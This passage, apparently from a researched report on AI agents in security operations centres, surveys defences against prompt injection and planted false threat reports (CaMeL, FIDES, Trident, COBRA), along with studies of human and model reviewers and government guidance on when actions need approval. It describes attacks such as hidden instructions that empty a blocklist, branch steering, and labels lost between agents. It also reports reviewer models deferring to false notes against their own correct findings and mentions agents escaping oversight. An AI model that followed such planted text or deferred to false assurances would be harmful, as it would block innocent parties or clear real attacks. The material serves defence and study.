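AuthRank scores whole documents, which seems to be the hardest problem to fix. Jia and colleagues found that planted documents sometimes gained links from genuine ones because much of the planted text was true. The Papermoth post similarly contains five accurate sentences and one false one. When the researchers scored individual claims instead, they separated true from false material well but had difficulty turning the claim scores back into document scores. This might matter less for a blocklist, since each entry rests on a particular claim.

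### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some newer designs label text by origin and limit what outside text can do, without trying to judge whether its source is credible. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. A reading model extracts information from outside text but has no tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels before every action.

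For the Papermoth post, the planning model's program might be:

```
page   = fetch("blog.example/papermoth")          untrusted
values = reader("List the attackers' servers", page)   untrusted
for v in values:
    block(v)         decision: trusted    address: untrusted
```

If the post contains an instruction to disable the firewall, the planning model never receives it, and the program has no step that disables anything. The reading model might follow the instruction, but it can only return values. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't defeat it.

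*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable, which the planner can pass to other tools without seeing the text. The planner may also open the text, but everything it decides from then on counts as untrusted. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is also labelled untrusted. Before an important action, such as sending money, FIDES checks that the decision came only from trusted data.

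By 2026 these designs had reached products. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as part of the company's toolkit for building agents, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an experimental version in its GitHub coding assistant. That version labels material from public code repositories as untrusted and from private ones as trusted. Copying this choice could be risky for a security team, because its logs are private but contain visitors' text, as in the fail2ban case. The team would have to label each field of a log line separately.

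### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with instructions planted in emails, files and web pages. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted instructions, while FIDES with its checks turned on carried out none.

When there was no attack, though, FIDES completed fewer tasks. Average completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, fell from about 82% to 52% with GPT-4o, and from about 81% to 62% with o1, a stronger model. Most of the remaining loss with o1 was in banking and messaging, where over 40% of tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. Investigating an alert usually requires this too.

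*Trident* (2026) compares several designs on AgentDojo and on a new benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to the untrusted text. A typical request is to take care of whatever a caterer's email asks for. The following results are for GPT-4.1, with every request for approval granted:

| Design | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject: attacks that succeeded |
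| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL and FIDES were very safe on ReplanInject, but mostly because they did so little. Trident's developers ran this comparison, and FIDES did much worse in it than in its own developers' test, which used a different model and different software. An AgentDojo run with Trident cost $0.119 on average, ten times as much as a run without a defence.

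The benefit depends on the model too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence, and adding CaMeL cut its completed tasks from 86.6% to 46.4%. But 12.9% of the ReplanInject attacks succeeded against the same undefended model. These attacks were also mostly fixed texts, so a patient attacker might succeed more often.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that completion rates make these designs look worse than they are, because an ordinary agent should ask a person before each important action, while a labelled one needs to ask only when a check fails. With no human help allowed, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and their own design, Prudentia, 59.1%. This is a fair argument for a team that approves everything by hand, but it doesn't apply to one that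 already lets its agent act alone.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But an analyst who endorsed the Papermoth post because most of it was right would also mark its false sixth sentence as trusted.

### False facts in permitted fields

In the program above, the user decides to block addresses, but the post supplies them. CaMeL would run the program as written and block the payroll company, because the post puts a false value in the address field and contains no injected command for CaMeL to stop.

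The team could require the addresses to be trusted too. Then no address from any outside report could reach the firewall without approval, which would be safe but would end automatic blocking based on reports.

Hidden instructions can also still work if they change only the values. The reading model might follow the white-text instruction from the earlier Papermoth example and return an empty list, and the loop would then have nothing to block. Costa and colleagues describe the same weakness using an email that contains an instruction to return an empty summary. Their count of successful attacks excludes those that only change text, such as an instruction to call a particular place "incredibly gorgeous". That is reasonable for a travel assistant, but in threat intelligence later programs act on the text.

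False data can also determine which action a system takes when its plan contains a condition. Suppose a plan closes an alert if a report describes the domain as harmless, and isolates the laptop otherwise. Attackers can then get the alert closed by publishing a report that calls the domain harmless. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduced the term "branch steering" for this.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested branch steering on agents that operate websites and other programs. The attack succeeded in 87.8% of 74 cases against a version of CaMeL, nearly as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). Their defense, COBRA, fixes in advance which values and destinations each branch may use. It reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and kept 97% of normal performance. COBRA doesn't check whether the report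 is true, so it would help less where a permitted action, such as closing an alert, is itself harmful.

Trident limits how much untrusted text can influence the plan. Its planner can have the reading model extract or write free text, but the planner gets back only a sealed reference, which it can pass to a tool without reading the text. The planner sees an answer only if the question has a fixed set of possible answers, and each answer it sees uses up part of a budget. A question with m possible answers uses log₂ m bits, so a yes-or-no question uses 1 bit and a choice among three suppliers uses about 1.6. With a total budget of b bits, and everything else held constant, an attacker can cause at most 2^b different sequences of actions. The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer.

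The bound is loose in practice. Typical ReplanInject runs used 19 to 26 bits for answers and another 5 to 10 for reports of success or failure. Even a budget of 24 bits would allow about 17 million sequences, and a single bit can decide between closing an alert and isolating a laptop.

Trident's restrictions on values are more useful here. When its agent pays the caterer, the email can influence which of three known suppliers receives the money, but the account number has to come from the company's own records. The amount can come from the email, up to $5,000. A false invoice could therefore make the company overpay a real supplier, but not send money to a stranger's account.

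A blocklist has no obvious equivalent of the supplier records. The team's own sandbox run wouldn't serve as one, because the malware's author decides what the malware contacts. Papermoth already loads weather.example and could just as easily contact the payroll company. *Trident* counts a value as trusted only if no attacker can influence it. Very little threat intelligence would qualify, because nearly all of it describes things that attackers made.

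### Labels that get lost

Labels showing where text came from protect a system only while they stay attached to the text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and the last sent messages. An instruction planted in the database had no effect on the agent that read it. But the coordinating agent put the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

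The researchers' solution sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

Files can lose their labels in the same way. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line system for agents, therefore stores a label with each file, so that text an agent saves today is still marked untrusted when it opens the file tomorrow. An agent's memory is harder to handle. If a model reads the Papermoth post on Monday and notes that Papermoth attacks payroll companies, the note may affect its verdict on an alert on Friday, although it contains no words from the post. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, 2026) presents a system that looks for such influence, including through rewording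 and memory. On 400 test scenarios, it detected flows of untrusted data much better than FIDES did. It works after the event, so it can't block an action, but it could help a team find decisions that rest on a retracted report.

Counting everything a model has read as a source for each claim would make a retraction remove too much, although it would be simpler. If the model read 40 reports before writing one night's blocklist, withdrawing one of them would cast doubt on every entry.

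Labels are also easily lost when organisations share data. STIX has markings that restrict who may read and share a record, but no standard field for whether a claim came from untrusted text. Company A's system might correctly label 198.51.100.20 as coming from untrusted text, but if Company A then shares the address in its feed, Company B receives the indicator without the label.

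## Human review: trials, field studies and surveys of analysts

Labels and provenance records can limit the damage from a false report, but they cannot show whether the payroll company's address belongs to an attacker. In many systems, a person makes that decision. Researchers can measure how much reviewers help by planting wrong verdicts and counting how many they catch.

### Microsoft's trial of an email agent

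Microsoft sells an agent that sorts emails employees report as possible phishing. It labels each one malicious or not malicious, and closes those it labels not malicious without an analyst looking at them. Bono (2025), who works at Microsoft, tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

Each analyst judged 25 real emails. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

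- 52 controls got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 56 analysts saw the agent's verdict on each email, and the emails with a "malicious" verdict came first.
- 59 analysts got the emails in the agent's order but saw no verdicts and did not know about the agent.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original collection correctly, including 11 malicious ones. That left no errors for the analysts to catch, so Bono planted some by reversing verdicts and attaching explanations that suited the emails. For example, Bono gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation the agent had written for a genuine one. Every set of 25 emails included one attack wrongly judged "not malicious" and one harmless email wrongly judged "malicious". Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" ones and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct, which was true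 of the emails they received.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the controls, and their F1 score rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. These figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts review only the emails it calls malicious, so they never see a harmless email and their precision is automatically 100%. Microsoft measured the agent's precision and recall at about 80% on larger samples. At that accuracy, the analysts were 5.0 times as fast as the controls and their F1 score was 0.77, but they found no more of the attacks. Roughly four-fifths of the speed gain came from skipping emails the agent had cleared.

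Bono also had the analysts judge the cleared emails, to find out how the verdicts influenced them:

| Agent's verdict | Email | Analysts who saw the verdict: wrong | Controls: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | Attack | 12% | 18% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious (planted error) | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious (planted error) | Attack | 46% | 17% |

Correct verdicts helped, especially on harmless emails. But a false "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the 46% is about 26 of 56 people, and the true rate could plausibly be from 33% to 59%.

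The false "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect, but the groups were so small that the trial could have missed a difference of up to about 25 points. Bono concludes that the analysts were not accepting these verdicts without checking them, and they did spend 53% more time on malicious emails than the controls did. About half of the analysts in both groups still called the harmless email malicious, so a human check would have stopped only about half of these false blocks.

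### Reviewing what the agent clears

Bono recommends that people not review the emails that the agent clears, because reviewers mostly agree with the agent anyway. The trial's figures give this some support. Among 20 cleared emails, one of them an attack, an analyst who saw the agent's verdicts would catch 0.54 attacks on average and wrongly flag 2.7 harmless emails, or about five false alarms for every attack caught. Those 20 emails would also take up most of the analyst's time.

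This reasoning works if the agent's mistakes are accidents. An attacker, however, can choose which mistakes the agent makes, by trying out different emails until one gets through. The trial's error rates give a rough idea of the difference this makes. Let *a* be the share of attacks that the agent clears:

```
share of attacks missed

cleared emails closed unread      a + (1 − a) × 0.12
cleared emails reviewed           a × 0.46 + (1 − a) × 0.12
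```

| Attacks that the agent clears | Missed if nobody reviews cleared emails | Missed if analysts review them and see the verdict | Missed by analysts without the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 20% | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| All | 100% | 46% | 17% |

In the last row, the attacker has found a kind of email that the agent always clears. Review still catches 54% of these attacks, and closing the emails unread catches none.

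The 54% may be too optimistic. Bono's planted errors were ordinary attacks with a changed label, but an email written to deceive the agent might also deceive people. The analysts also expected one in 20 cleared emails to be an attack, and would probably check less carefully if they almost never found one.

A less time-consuming option is to have analysts review a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdict, since the controls caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly cleared. This would work well against mass campaigns but badly against targeted attacks. If an attacker's email reaches 50 employees who all report it, and the team reviews 5% of cleared emails, the chance of catching at least one copy is about 88%, assuming that analysts judge each copy independently. If the email goes to only one person, the chance is about 4%.

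### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

Microsoft's trial similarly made it easy to agree with the agent's verdict. The verdict appeared on the main page, while the email was behind a link and the agent's explanation was in a text file in the same folder. Bono also paid analysts partly by how fast they finished. Accepting the verdict was therefore the quickest way through the queue, although attacks earned four times as many points as harmless emails.

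Training seems to help people reject wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public did an identification task with AI advice. When the advice was wrong on easy items, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public.

Some researchers doubt that automation bias matters much among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, and three other studies of that kind found only weak evidence of bias. Many of the studies that found strong evidence paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, and those workers had little reason to check anything.

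Microsoft's trial is an important exception because its participants were professional analysts doing a realistic task. But they were not protecting their own employer, and might have been more careful if they had been.

### Correct verdicts and poor explanations

Reviewers can also be right without knowing why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 working analysts six real alarms from their own SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why, using their usual tools but no AI.

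The analysts made 72 judgments about six alarms and got 60 (83%) right. Four of the six alarms were false, so an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. Analysts gave both the correct verdict and a technically accurate explanation in only 22 cases (31%).

The gap was widest for an alarm that developers had set off with ordinary work. Eleven analysts recognised it as false, but only one could explain the cause, and some said that it had felt normal. For a true alarm about a malicious script, some analysts wrote only that the security software had recognised the script as malicious, which gives no independent reason to believe the alarm.

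Many analysts complained of missing information. Nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's list of equipment, but they could not find it in the time they had. Moosmann and colleagues suggest that some analysts may have understood more than they wrote down. The analysts also could not consult coworkers as they normally would. The study involved 12 people from one SOC, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

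Analysts can reasonably rely on intuition for routine alarms, but it is a weak check on a model. A model always gives a fluent explanation, and an analyst relying on intuition has no explanation of their own to compare it with. Intuition can also miss attacks because attackers try to make their traffic look normal.

Checking a model's explanation also takes time. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, summarise 50 real incidents at Google. Google's analysts compared these summaries with human-written ones. They found factual errors in the model's version in 42% of 211 comparisons, and in the human version in 4%. One summary gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware, an error that could easily become a false label in a threat feed.

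Analysts then edited some of the model's drafts and wrote other summaries from scratch. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing took 310, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons. One participant said that when the model made things up, checking its facts took longer than starting over. A better model would need fewer corrections, but reviewers would then have less reason to look for errors.

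### A second model as the reviewer

A company with too few analysts might use a second model to check the first. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested how 11 model configurations treat evidence from another program. Each model had to decide whether code contained a security flaw, and received notes from a code-analysis tool. Some notes were deliberately false. False assurances described a safety check that the code lacked, and false alarms reported an existing check as missing. The models were also given the code, so they could have verified every note.

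False assurances lowered one DeepSeek model's detection of real flaws to 64%, from 75% with true notes about the same operations. In a follow-up with seven other models, they lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points for four. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. They raised the share of safe code that the DeepSeek model judged correctly from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the check and found it.

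The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each claim, it rejected 76% of the false assurances, nearly the same share as for false alarms. So it could usually find the error but had not checked for it until asked. Microsoft's analysts were similarly much more likely to be misled by a verdict that no further investigation was needed.

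Attackers can exploit this. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who hid 32 of 33 real flaws from automated reviewers by attaching misleading descriptions to the code.

Better instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Accuracy under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% when the prompt presented assurances as claims to verify, but a repeat on new code showed no significant gain. A separate verification step was more dependable. One request checked each note against the code, and a second made the judgment with a list of the notes the code contradicted. On new code, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Another model's gain was half as large and not significant.

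In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave the reviewing models more ways to check other agents' work before grading it, letting them run code, search databases and open files. The researchers then added a sentence saying that an expert had reviewed the work and was confident that it had failed or succeeded, whichever contradicted the model's earlier verdict. This led the models to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts.

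In one case the agent's job was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The reviewing model confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then marked the work as failed because of the note. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models tested, the model reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. Giving a reviewer better tools would not prevent that kind of error.

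Brown and colleagues found that false notes of failure usually misled the models more than false notes of success, which seems to contradict Liu and Gao. The difference may come from how specific the notes were. A model can refute an alarm about a missing safety check by finding the check, but a claim that some requirement was not met is much harder to refute, and a model can find some fault in almost any piece of work. A security team should therefore test its reviewing model with both kinds of false note.

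In the experiments, a note that asserted a problem also influenced the reviewer far more than one that only asked it to check for the problem. This suggests that when two models are connected, the second should receive the evidence and the question without the first model's answer.

### What practitioners report

People who work in security operations want help from AI but mostly do not want it to act alone. In a survey of 18 practitioners by Vasan and colleagues, 15 saw filtering noisy logs as a good use for AI, but 16 questioned whether it could do this reliably. On sharing intelligence, 14 lacked confidence that AI would do it correctly, and 13 expected it to introduce inaccuracies. Respondents picked these concerns from a list, which may have prompted some of their answers. Few used language models for this work, so many of their doubts were probably based on expectation rather than experience.

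Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, studied 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025 about language models in security work. Opinions about speed were positive in 54 of 64 cases. Opinions about reliability were negative in 55 of 58, and opinions about letting the tools work without supervision were negative in 41 of 47.

Only five posts described a model that handled whole classes of routine tasks by itself. One was from a self-described security chief whose system isolated computers and disabled suspicious accounts. Experiences with review varied widely. One analyst cut the time to assess an alert from about 45 minutes to under two, while another spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents.

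The posts were anonymous and are too old to show how many companies now let models act. But Nath and colleagues identify a problem that better models could make worse. Analysts need experience to review a model's decisions, and they have traditionally gained it by doing the routine work that models now do. One poster's company had dismissed all eight of its junior analysts after software took over their work.

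Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Most valued models for reports and summaries but rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. False alarms have long been the main burden of SOC work, but these practitioners worried more that relying on models would lead them to miss attacks, a concern that Microsoft's trial suggests is justified.

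The interviewers had included over-reliance in a list of five risks to discuss, but the participants raised prompt injection and data poisoning themselves. Many were still willing to adopt the tools because they felt that competitors left them little choice.

### What a working checkpoint needs

Reviewers first need enough time for each request. If Claude Opus 4.8 listed indicators at the same rate as in the sandbox experiments, 100 reports a day would produce about 1,040 requests for approval. The analysts in Bono's study seem to have taken about two minutes per email. The paper labels its times as seconds, but 50 seconds is too short to open and judge 25 emails, so the times are probably in minutes. The analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues had five minutes per alarm, and most said this was too short.

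```
1,040 requests × 2 minutes = about 35 hours a day
1,040 requests × 5 minutes = about 87 hours a day
```

Four analysts who did nothing else for eight hours would have 32 hours between them, so they could keep up only by approving some requests without reading them. This can become a habit, often called approval fatigue, when requests are frequent and nearly always fine. Sessions in Microsoft's trial and in the studies by Moosmann and by Kramer and colleagues mostly lasted about an hour or less, so they could not measure how attention declines over weeks. A team can protect its reviewers by deciding which actions need approval and sending them fewer requests.

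The order of information also matters. Suppose an analyst has to approve the block on the payroll company's address, and the system could show either of these screens:

```
SCREEN A
Agent's verdict: MALICIOUS, high confidence
Block 198.51.100.20?
[Approve]    [Refuse and write a reason]

SCREEN B
Claim         "The malware also contacts 198.51.100.20."
Source        one blog post, author unknown to us
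Scanners      0 of 95 malicious
Owner         payroll company, same address for 6 years
Our traffic   37 staff computers connected this month
[Block]    [Do not block]    [Need more evidence]
The agent's verdict appears after you choose.
```

On screen A, the analyst can judge only whether the agent is usually right. Screen B shows evidence from outside the post, which analysts need because experts have accepted most fake reports when they had only the text to judge by.

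Screen B also makes the analyst decide first. Liu and Gao cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which deciding first reduced people's over-reliance on AI. It may not help when the reviewer is a model, since in Liu and Gao's own test it did little to protect the model from false assurances.

Screen A makes refusal harder than approval, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that even a little extra effort discourages corrections. Analysts also need the authority to refuse or delay a request. They have little power to stop a block if their manager ranks them by speed, or if the block takes effect automatically when they don't answer in time.

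A team can test whether its checkpoint works by planting wrong verdicts among the real requests, as Bono did, and preventing them from taking effect. If the team handles 200 requests a day, planting five errors daily would add little work and give 100 results in 20 working days. The measured catch rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish a rate of 54%, as among Microsoft's analysts who saw a false clearance, from the 83% among controls.

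The planted errors should include false blocks and false clearances, and should change often so that reviewers do not learn to recognise them. If the catch rate is low, the team can shorten the queue or switch from screen A to screen B, then measure again the following month.

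## Which outputs should not be acted on automatically

Reviewers can properly check only a limited number of requests, so a security team has to choose which outputs need approval. Since 2025, government agencies in several countries have published relevant advice. They broadly agree that a person should approve actions with serious or lasting effects, but they offer much less help with false claims in the text a system reads.

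### What government agencies recommend

The strictest general advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, released in May with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. It advises companies to classify each action by its possible impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to have a person approve an action beforehand if a mistake would have serious consequences. Its examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. It also says that requests to delete logs should wait for a person's approval.

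The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. This matters in a SOC because an agent misled by an attacker's cover story will probably also treat its next action as routine.

The agencies suggest having several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes. This is weak protection against planted text because all the agents may read the same false post. In experiments, reviewing models also often accepted a false note even when they had the means to check it.

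Earlier advice on SOAR software is more favourable to automation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which CISA and other agencies helped write, lists isolating a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as examples of automated responses. The agencies warn that a badly configured platform may treat normal behaviour as an attack and disrupt services. They consider SOAR usually unsuitable for an organisation that has no SIEM, has only just set one up, or lacks an experienced security team. They also suggest asking lawyers or compliance staff what legal problems an automatic response might cause.

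The two documents are hard to reconcile, since revoking an employee's credentials is not obviously a low-risk task. The documents differ partly because SOAR software follows steps people wrote in advance, while an agent chooses its own. But in many systems now, a model gives the verdict and SOAR software carries out the fixed steps. A company with such a system could read one document as supporting automatic action and the other as warning against it.

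The agencies are firmest about industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as power stations and water treatment plants. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the NSA (2025) and other agencies released that December, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. The agencies want companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to be able to return to manual operation or conventional automation. They also ask operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, because even a program that is right 99% of the time can produce mostly false blocks, as in the earlier model of a blocklist.

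According to the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq, the US standards institute NIST asks organisations, in a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity, to define who approves defensive actions that AI helps with. Digital Watch reports in *France’s ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* that France's cybersecurity agency and its partners advise against using AI to automate critical actions without safeguards.

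### How the advice treats untrusted text

The guidance on agents covers prompt injection. The agencies describe phishing emails that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and web searches that bring hostile instructions into a model's input. They recommend filters and a clear ranking of whose instructions the model should follow. But when they discuss data poisoning, they mean corrupted training data, not a false statement in a public report that a model reads correctly and passes on.

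Two of their recommendations come close to it. Agents should consider how far they can trust each source, and companies should check the critical parts of an output against several sources. The recommendations give no detail on how to judge trust or on the danger of sources copying each other. Three feeds that repeat the Papermoth post would satisfy a simple version of the second recommendation.

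The SIEM and SOAR guidance encourages companies to load threat feeds and use detection rules from the community, partly because ready-made rules are quicker to deploy. Its section on the risks of automated responses covers poor configuration but not false or planted entries. A company that configures everything correctly could still block the payroll company because of such an entry. The guidance on industrial systems mentions prompt injection and data poisoning only briefly.

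NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), written with the NSA and CISA, deliberately leaves this problem aside. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They cover "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's rules or escapes oversight without anyone having instructed it to. NIST and its partners count prompt injection as an instruction, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that blocks the payroll company because of a false report would not fit the definition either, because it has done what its operator wanted.

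This limit is reasonable for a document about agents that misbehave on their own, but it means that a company counting only control incidents would miss both kinds of attack described here.

### The case for acting quickly

Waiting for approval can also do harm. In late November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warned that attackers were using AI agents to automate parts of their intrusions. CISA had responded to many such incidents at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers used familiar methods but worked faster and against more targets.

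CISA gives no times. The only figure here is second-hand. Breaking Agent's *Security reports warn agentic AI is driving new breach patterns* says attackers take under 30 minutes on average to get from the first computer they control to another (the "breakout time"), and attributes this to a March 2026 report by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton.

If that is roughly right, a queue of alarms could use up the whole half hour. Analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues had five minutes per alarm. At that pace, an alarm with six others ahead of it waits 30 minutes before anyone opens it, and at a company with no night shift it may wait until morning. Blackpoint Cyber reports that its agent contains a compromised account in under two minutes on average.

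A short block is also often cheap. Suppose *p* is the probability that the target is really malicious, *D* is the extra damage from waiting if it is, and *B* is the damage from acting wrongly until somebody reverses the action. With invented amounts, acting before review pays off under these conditions:

```
act first if      p × D > (1 − p) × B
which means       p > B / (B + D)

isolate one laptop          B = $50      D = $5,000    p > 1%
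block the payroll company   B = $5,000   D = $500      p > 91%
on payday
```

Isolating the laptop makes sense even if the suspicion is right only one time in fifty. Blocking the payroll company requires much stronger evidence, because its customers lose a lot from a false block and gain little from a correct one.

The calculation becomes unreliable when outsiders can write the evidence. Anyone who can make a laptop look 5% suspicious can get it isolated whenever they like. The calculation also treats each action separately. One accountant can manage without a laptop for an hour, but if a bad rule isolates all 60 accountants' laptops on payday, the company may be unable to pay its staff. A security team may also leave the payroll company's losses out of *B* because someone else bears them.

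CISA recommends that organisations designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. A company could apply the same idea to software by having a person approve a type of action and its conditions in advance, then letting a program carry it out without waiting for further approval. This removes the delay, but nobody checks the evidence in each case. Preapproval therefore suits actions that do little harm when the evidence is false.

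### Four questions about an output

A team can sort most outputs by asking four questions:

1. **Can someone undo it?** Removing a firewall entry takes seconds, but that does not pay wages that were due yesterday. The answer also depends on whether anyone would notice the mistake. A wrongly closed alert is easy to reopen, except that nobody has a reason to look at it again.
2. **How many systems does it touch?** The count should include other people's. Blocking 203.0.113.45 is one firewall entry, but it cuts off 140 other websites.
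3. **Could the suspected party have written the evidence?** If the output clears someone, this is the person with the most to gain from lying. If it accuses someone, the question has to cover the accuser and anybody else who might want the target blocked.
4. **What does an hour's delay cost?** The answer should assume that the team takes any smaller step available in the meantime. For example, a company that wants a phishing site taken down can block it for its own staff at once, so waiting an hour to send the takedown request costs the company itself little.

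The tables below apply the four questions, and the last column gives the basis for each entry. "Guidance" means government agencies recommend human approval or automatic action of this kind. "Evidence" means a recorded case or an experiment shows the harm. "Reasoning" means the entry follows only from the questions. Even where there is evidence of harm, nobody has tested whether these rules reduce it.

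These outputs should wait for a person:

| Output | Can someone undo it? | Systems touched | Could an outsider have written the evidence? | Cost of an hour's delay | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete records or logs | Only from a backup | One to many | Often | Usually low | Guidance |
| Ask a host or registrar to take down someone's site | Slowly, and others decide | The site and all its visitors | Yes | Low for the team after a local block, higher for other victims | Evidence |
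| Block a shared address | Yes | Every site or user behind it | Yes | Moderate | Evidence |
| Disable an administrator | Yes, if another administrator can still log in | Everything that person runs | Partly | Possibly very high | Reasoning |
| Add an exception or mute a rule | Yes, but few would notice the error | All future matches | Yes | More false alarms | Reasoning |
| Close an alert because of text inside it | Yes, but few would notice the error | One incident, which may spread | Yes, and the suspect probably did | An analyst's time | Evidence |
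| Publish an indicator to outsiders | Only where recipients process the withdrawal | Unknown | Yes | Others stay exposed for longer | Evidence |
| Change physical equipment | Sometimes not | Machinery and people | Sometimes | High in an emergency | Guidance |

These can run automatically within limits:

| Output | Can someone undo it? | Systems touched | Could an outsider have written the evidence? | Cost of an hour's delay | Basis |
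| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag a record | Yes | One record | Yes | Low | Reasoning |
| Add a rule that only raises alerts | Yes | The analysts' queue | Yes | Moderate | Reasoning |
| Block one unshared domain or address for a few hours | Yes, and it ends by itself | One organisation | Yes | Sometimes high | Reasoning |
| Isolate one ordinary computer | Yes, within minutes | One computer | Partly | Often high | Guidance, reasoning |
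| Stop the company's own agent | Yes | One agent and its tasks | Partly | High if it is misbehaving | Guidance |

The SIEM and SOAR guidance lists isolating a computer as an example of an automated response. The narrow limits on isolation are this report's own reasoning. For stopping an agent, NIST and its partners recommend enforcing set responses automatically and having ways to block or terminate the agent quickly. An attacker could sometimes provoke a stop, but the company would usually lose only some of the agent's working time.

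Disabling an administrator's account is the hardest case. An intruder using the account can switch off security tools within minutes, which is a strong reason to act quickly. But an outsider may be able to produce part of the evidence, for example by repeatedly trying to log in as that administrator, and a locked-out administrator can't fix the mistake. As a compromise, the program could end the account's current sessions and require a new login with a second factor, such as a security key. The company should also keep an emergency account that no program can disable. Commercial products such as Blackpoint's already go further and contain accounts automatically.

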